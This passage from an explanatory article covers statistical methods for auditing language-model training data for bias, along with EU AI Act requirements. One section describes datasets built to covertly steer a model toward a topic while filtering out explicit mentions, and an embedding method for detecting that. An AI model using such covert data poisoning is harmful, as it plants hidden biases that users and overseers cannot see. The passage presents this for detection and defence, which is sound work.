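Recall matters much less. If it were 70% instead of 80%, the corrected share would rise only from 1.0% to 1.15%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the correction and proposes a way to divide the labelling between positive and negative examples to shrink the error margin. With bias this rare, nearly all the examples should be harmless, because the harmless examples determine the specificity.

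The correction is less reliable when the detector is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the formula's denominator is Youden's J, a common summary of a test's quality. A detector that guesses at random has a J of 0, and as J approaches 0, the correction becomes unstable and its error margin can widen sharply.

The formula also assumes that the detector makes errors at the same rate in the corpus as in the test. This assumption fails for the stereotype detector that Görge and colleagues built. On their 134 test sentences, the full system wrongly flagged 15 of 104 harmless sentences, or 14%. In all of Small Heap, it marked only 2.8% of the sentences about gender, age or religion for removal. With these figures, the formula gives an impossible share of about minus 25%. The test set was deliberately rich in borderline sentences, so its error rates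 don't apply to the corpus.

An auditor cannot correct a detector's flag rate for missed cases if the detector flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that screened conversations with automated transaction agents and recognised only about a fifth of the problem patterns. In one batch it flagged no turns. The paper concludes that a near-zero rate from such a detector cannot be used to judge how common the problem is. For batches with some flags, it estimates that the true rate was three to six times the flagged rate, but treats this as a rough illustration because the researchers measured recall on patterns and the flag rate on single turns. An auditor who uses recall measured on documents to correct a count of sentences introduces the same mismatch.

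### What a random human-labelled sample adds

A simpler way to estimate the share of biased sentences is to have people label a random sample, without using the detector. If they find 10 biased sentences in 1,000, the estimate is 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Using the same labels to estimate the detector's error rates and correct its count gives a wider interval, from 0 to about 2.8%. Counting the human labels is therefore better for a single corpus with rare bias. The correction becomes useful when an auditor has already measured the error rates on a very large sample and can reuse them on new text of the same kind.

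*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also describes PPI++, a method that combines the two sources:

estimate = biased share in the sample + λ × (flag rate in the corpus − flag rate in the sample)

Suppose that people find 12 biased sentences in the sample and that the detector flags 6.3% of the sample but 5.75% of the corpus. The sample probably has a slightly higher share of biased sentences than the corpus, so the method lowers the estimate. The auditor chooses the λ that makes the margin of error narrowest, here about 0.14, and the estimate falls from 1.2% to 1.12%. The margin is only about 5% narrower than with the human labels alone, because about 86% of the detector's flags are wrong.

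When the labelled passages come in clusters, the auditor can calculate the margin of error by resampling. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this method to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. Its classifier correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers drew 82 papers at random, allowing repeats, and randomly varied the classifier's two error rates to reflect sampling error. They then recalculated the share of similar pairs, corrected for classifier error. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. Drawing whole papers instead of single pairs accounts for the resemblance between pairs from the same paper, and a corpus auditor can draw whole documents for the same reason.

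Their classifier's false-alarm rate was 3.2%, so when it flagged a smaller share than that, the corrected share would have been negative, and they set it to zero. Such a zero means the classifier can't distinguish the true share from its own errors. The 94 dissimilar pairs used to estimate the false-alarm rate are also too few for a rare bias, since the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

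### Checking the text that the detector passed

Having people check only the flagged sentences, where biased text is easier to find, measures a detector's precision but not its recall. A detector that flagged a tenth as many sentences as the company's, with the same 14% precision, would catch 800 biased sentences instead of 8,000, yet the two would score the same on this check. A stricter cut-off doesn't reliably make the flags more accurate, since the dialect classifier was wrong more often when it was more confident.

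Missed biased sentences are hard to find because they are rare. In the company's corpus, 2,000 of the 942,500 unflagged sentences are biased, about 1 in 471. If annotators label 500 flagged and 500 unflagged sentences, they can expect to find about 70 biased sentences among the flagged and one among the unflagged. Finding only one would be consistent with about 50 to 10,000 missed sentences in the corpus, so recall could be anywhere from 44% to 99%. Labelling 5,000 unflagged sentences and finding 11 biased ones would narrow the range for recall to 68–89%.

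The auditor can save effort by sampling more heavily where misses are likely, provided that each sentence's chance of selection is known. For example, 100,000 unflagged sentences might score just below the detector's cut-off. If annotators label a random 1,000 of these and find 15 biased ones, the auditor estimates 1,500 misses in that group, because each labelled sentence represents 100. Annotators still need to label a smaller share of the remaining unflagged sentences, or the audit would overlook biased text that the detector scores as entirely harmless, such as a stereotype that uses no listed word.

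### What agreement between annotators shows

All these calculations treat the human labels as correct, so the auditor needs to know how reliable those labels are. The usual check is to give the same sentences to two or more people and calculate Cohen's kappa, which corrects their agreement for chance. Raw agreement is misleading when bias is rare. If two people each mark 10 of 1,000 sentences as biased and have 5 in common, they agree on 99% of all the sentences but on only a third of the 15 that at least one of them marked. They would agree on 98% of all the sentences by chance, so kappa is only 0.49.

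Kappa depends on how common the bias is in the sample, as well as on the annotators' skill. Suppose two annotators each recognise 80% of biased sentences and 95% of harmless ones, and make their errors independently. Their kappa would be 0.58 on a sample in which half the sentences are biased, but 0.10 on a random sample in which 1% are. Comparing kappas from two studies therefore means little unless the samples have similar shares of biased sentences, and an auditor should publish the raw counts as well.

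High agreement between annotators doesn't prove that their labels are right. If neither knows that a phrase is a local insult, both will label it harmless.

The form of the question also affects how much annotators agree. Görge and colleagues let their annotators choose among "not at all", "somewhat" and "very" stereotyping. With a scale like this, an auditor can tell whether annotators disagree about how strong a stereotype is or about whether there is one. A yes-or-no question would record both as the same disagreement.

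### When disagreement is information

Some disagreement among annotators is noise that occurs when people get tired or misread a sentence. An auditor can measure this noise by asking annotators to label some of the same sentences again a few weeks later. If an annotator often reverses earlier answers, the instructions are probably unclear or the annotator was careless.

Some disagreement among annotators is stable and follows their experience. A job reference might call a wheelchair user "an inspiration to us all, just for coming to work every day". Many readers would take that as praise, but many disabled people would object that it treats turning up as an achievement and ignores the person's work. If disabled annotators repeatedly mark the sentence as biased and the others never do, neither group is being careless. The auditor can look for such patterns by comparing agreement within each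 group of annotators with agreement between the groups.

A majority vote hides disagreement between groups of annotators. If only the two disabled annotators in a group of ten mark a sentence as harmful, it goes into the corpus as harmless. Adding annotators in the same proportions makes that outcome more certain. It is better to keep every label and report the share of each group that marked the sentence. The company then has to decide openly whose judgement to follow.

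*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists annotation bias as one of four kinds of bias in the datasets that researchers use to test models for fairness, and notes that crowdworkers' demographics can influence the data they produce. This is one reason to have members of the affected groups as judges. Group members are also more likely to recognise coded insults, know when a word is an in-joke, and have seen what happens when people believe a stereotype.

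Members of the same group can still disagree. Deas and colleagues' annotators all spoke African American Language, yet they agreed no better than chance on which texts reinforced stereotypes. An audit therefore needs several annotators from a group, and it should pay them properly for reading unpleasant text. Outsiders' answers can also be useful. If the harm is that employers will think less of women, what employers infer from a job reference is evidence about that harm, even when they see nothing wrong with the inference.

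### When one language model checks another

Human labels are expensive, so developers often have one language model label the text and another check the labels. The check works only if the two models make different mistakes. Suppose a corpus contains 100 biased sentences, and each model finds 80 of them with no false alarms. If their misses are independent, the checking model will find about 16 of the 20 that the labelling model missed. If both miss the same 20, it will find none, and the labelling model will appear to have 100% recall when measured against the checking model's answers, although its true recall is 80%.

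Similar models are likely to make the same mistakes because they were trained on much the same web text and sometimes on each other's output. If two models have the same prejudice, their agreement will look like evidence that their labels are correct. Udagawa and colleagues relied on Mixtral models for both the training and test labels of their regard classifier, so their test could not have revealed a prejudice those models shared.

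Using a checking model from a different developer helps somewhat, but the two models may still make the same mistakes. The auditor can find out how often they do by having people label a random sample that includes sentences on which the models agree. Reviewing only the disagreements saves money but misses these shared mistakes.

### Planting a known bias

Nobody knows how many biased passages a detector should find in natural text. An auditor can plant known biased passages in a copy of the corpus, run the whole audit on the copy and count how many of them it recovers. If the auditor plants 200 and the detector flags 150 of them, recall on planted text is 75%, with an interval from 69% to 80%. Finding 200 natural examples would mean labelling about 20,000 random sentences.

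The same method works for structural bias. The auditor could delete half the references for women engineers and see whether the audit reports a fall. To test for false alarms, the auditor can plant harmless passages that resemble biased ones, such as rebuttals of stereotypes.

Results on planted text are usually too good, because people tend to plant the kinds of bias they already know how to look for. Görge and colleagues' stereotype detector, for example, was far less accurate on real sentences than on constructed ones. Planting real passages, including subtle ones, that annotators have found in other references makes the test more realistic.

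A harder version of the test uses datasets that contain no openly biased passage. Draganov and colleagues had published sets of questions and answers that make a model trained on them favour a topic, such as Catholicism or New York City, although a filter had removed explicit mentions of it. None of the detectors they tried reliably found the bias, even when they configured them to look for the right topic. In September 2026, Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, got further by examining each dataset as a whole. Their method has four steps:

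1. Turn each answer into an embedding.
2. Subtract the average embedding of answers that unbiased models gave to the same question.
3. Average the differences over the whole dataset, so that a slight tilt in thousands of answers adds up.
4. Find the 20 words in a large vocabulary whose embeddings are closest to that average.

A hit means at least one of the 20 words relates to the planted topic, and a false alarm means at least one relates to a topic that nobody planted. Jürß and Liò compared Sentence-BERT, which uses how words combine in a text, with word2vec, which has one fixed list of numbers per word and does not use word order. The table shows results for a vocabulary of 50,000 common words. The last column is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing.

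| Source of the unbiased answers | Embedding | Hits | False alarms | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote the dataset | Sentence-BERT | 79% | 5% | 0.75 |
| The model that wrote the dataset | word2vec | 56% | 14% | 0.40 |
| Other models | Sentence-BERT | 14% | 0% | 0.34 |
| Other models | word2vec | 18% | 7% | 0.15 |

Sentence-BERT is clearly better than word2vec when the auditor knows which model wrote the dataset. Otherwise, both methods miss most of the biases, because part of the difference between the answers comes from the models' styles. Jürß and Liò got their best results with 780 selected Wikidata terms instead of common words. Sentence-BERT then had 97% hits and 7% false alarms with the right model and an adjustment for words that lie close to every dataset, compared with 57% and 11% with other models and no adjustment. The word2vec scores on these terms aren't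 a fair comparison, because 149 of them, including "New York City", were missing from its vocabulary.

Jürß and Liò conclude that Sentence-BERT does better in every case, which slightly overstates the result. With the 50,000 words, unbiased answers from other models and the adjustment, Sentence-BERT had no hits, while word2vec had a 13% hit rate.

The base-rate problem affects even the best result, a 97% hit rate with a 7% false-alarm rate. If 1 in 100 of the topics an auditor checks is really planted, only about 12% of the alarms are right. The method often finds the general area rather than the exact topic, confusing Reagan with Stalin and New York with the United Kingdom. It doesn't show whether a dataset favours its topic or attacks it. Each test dataset carried one bias throughout, so a dataset with only a few biased answers could be much harder to detect. Because the method compares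 answers to the same questions, it suits fine-tuning sets better than ordinary web text, which has no questions to put to another model.

Reading the data cannot replace such tests, because some ordinary-looking training data changes models in ways that readers often fail to foresee. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), machine-learning researchers tried to predict the effects of 64 datasets and were correct in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier model was correct in 86%.

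### What the report should record

Another team should be able to repeat the audit from its report and disagree with particular decisions. The company's auditor might record the following.

| Decision | Record |
|---|---|
| Harm | The sentence that defines it, and the harms left out |
| Groups | The word lists, with the rejected words and the reasons |
| Unit | Sentences for stereotypes, whole references for omissions |
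| Sample | The number of documents from each source and the method of selection |
| Detector | The model's version, its instructions, the cut-off and the data used to choose it |
| Human check | Every annotator's labels, and group membership if the annotators agree to share it |
| Results | The counts of flagged and unflagged text, and the error rates with their margins |

The data used to choose the cut-off should be separate from the data used to test it, or the error rates will look too low. If the company also reports that its edited corpus produced a fairer model, it needs to compare that model with one fine-tuned on the original text.

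Görge and colleagues' program keeps much of this record automatically. For each sentence, it stores the source document, the matched group words, the stereotype flag, the linguistic indicators, the strength score and any replacement text, so someone who objects to a deletion can trace the reason for it. *TechOps* (2025) offers documentation templates for the European Union's AI Act and describes the records the law requires, including data use, testing procedures and performance metrics.

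### What EU law requires

Article 10 of the AI Act makes part of this work compulsory, but only for high-risk AI systems, such as software for ranking job applications. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 10* requires providers to examine their training, validation and test data for possible biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Providers must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases, and identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance. The data must also be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, and as complete and free of errors as possible.

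These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for systems in the sensitive uses that the Act lists in Annex III, such as recruitment.
- **2 August 2028** for systems that form part of products already subject to EU safety law, which Annex I lists.

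A system that is already on the market when the rules begin to apply falls under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

A general-purpose language model isn't a high-risk system in itself, so a developer who assembles a pretraining corpus usually has no duties under Article 10. The Act gives such developers lighter duties, which have applied since August 2025. According to the copy of Annex XI in *AI Act Documents*, their technical documentation must cover how they obtained and selected their data and, where applicable, their "methods to detect identifiable biases". If the invented company builds its ranking system on someone else's model, the two companies must agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will provide, which may or may not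 include access to the pretraining corpus.

An audit can require sensitive data. To find out whether references treat Muslim applicants differently, the company may have to record which applicants are Muslim. EU data protection law gives special protection to data on religion, ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation. A new Article 4a in the Digital Omnibus permits providers to process such data to detect and correct bias when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They must restrict access, delete the data afterwards and record why they needed it. Other parties may not access the data, which could make it difficult to use outside annotators. The article extends the permission to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, but doesn't oblige them to look for bias.

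Article 10 sets no minimum recall, sample size or number of annotators. More detailed guidance may come from the draft European standard prEN 18283, dated November 2026 and listed by the German standards institute DIN as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The draft covers assessing and treating bias in AI systems, including bias in the data used to build or test them. Its summary refers to bias that is unwanted by the provider and deployer "according to their specification of the AI system". If the final standard relies heavily on that specification, an audit could miss a harm that neither company thought to specify.
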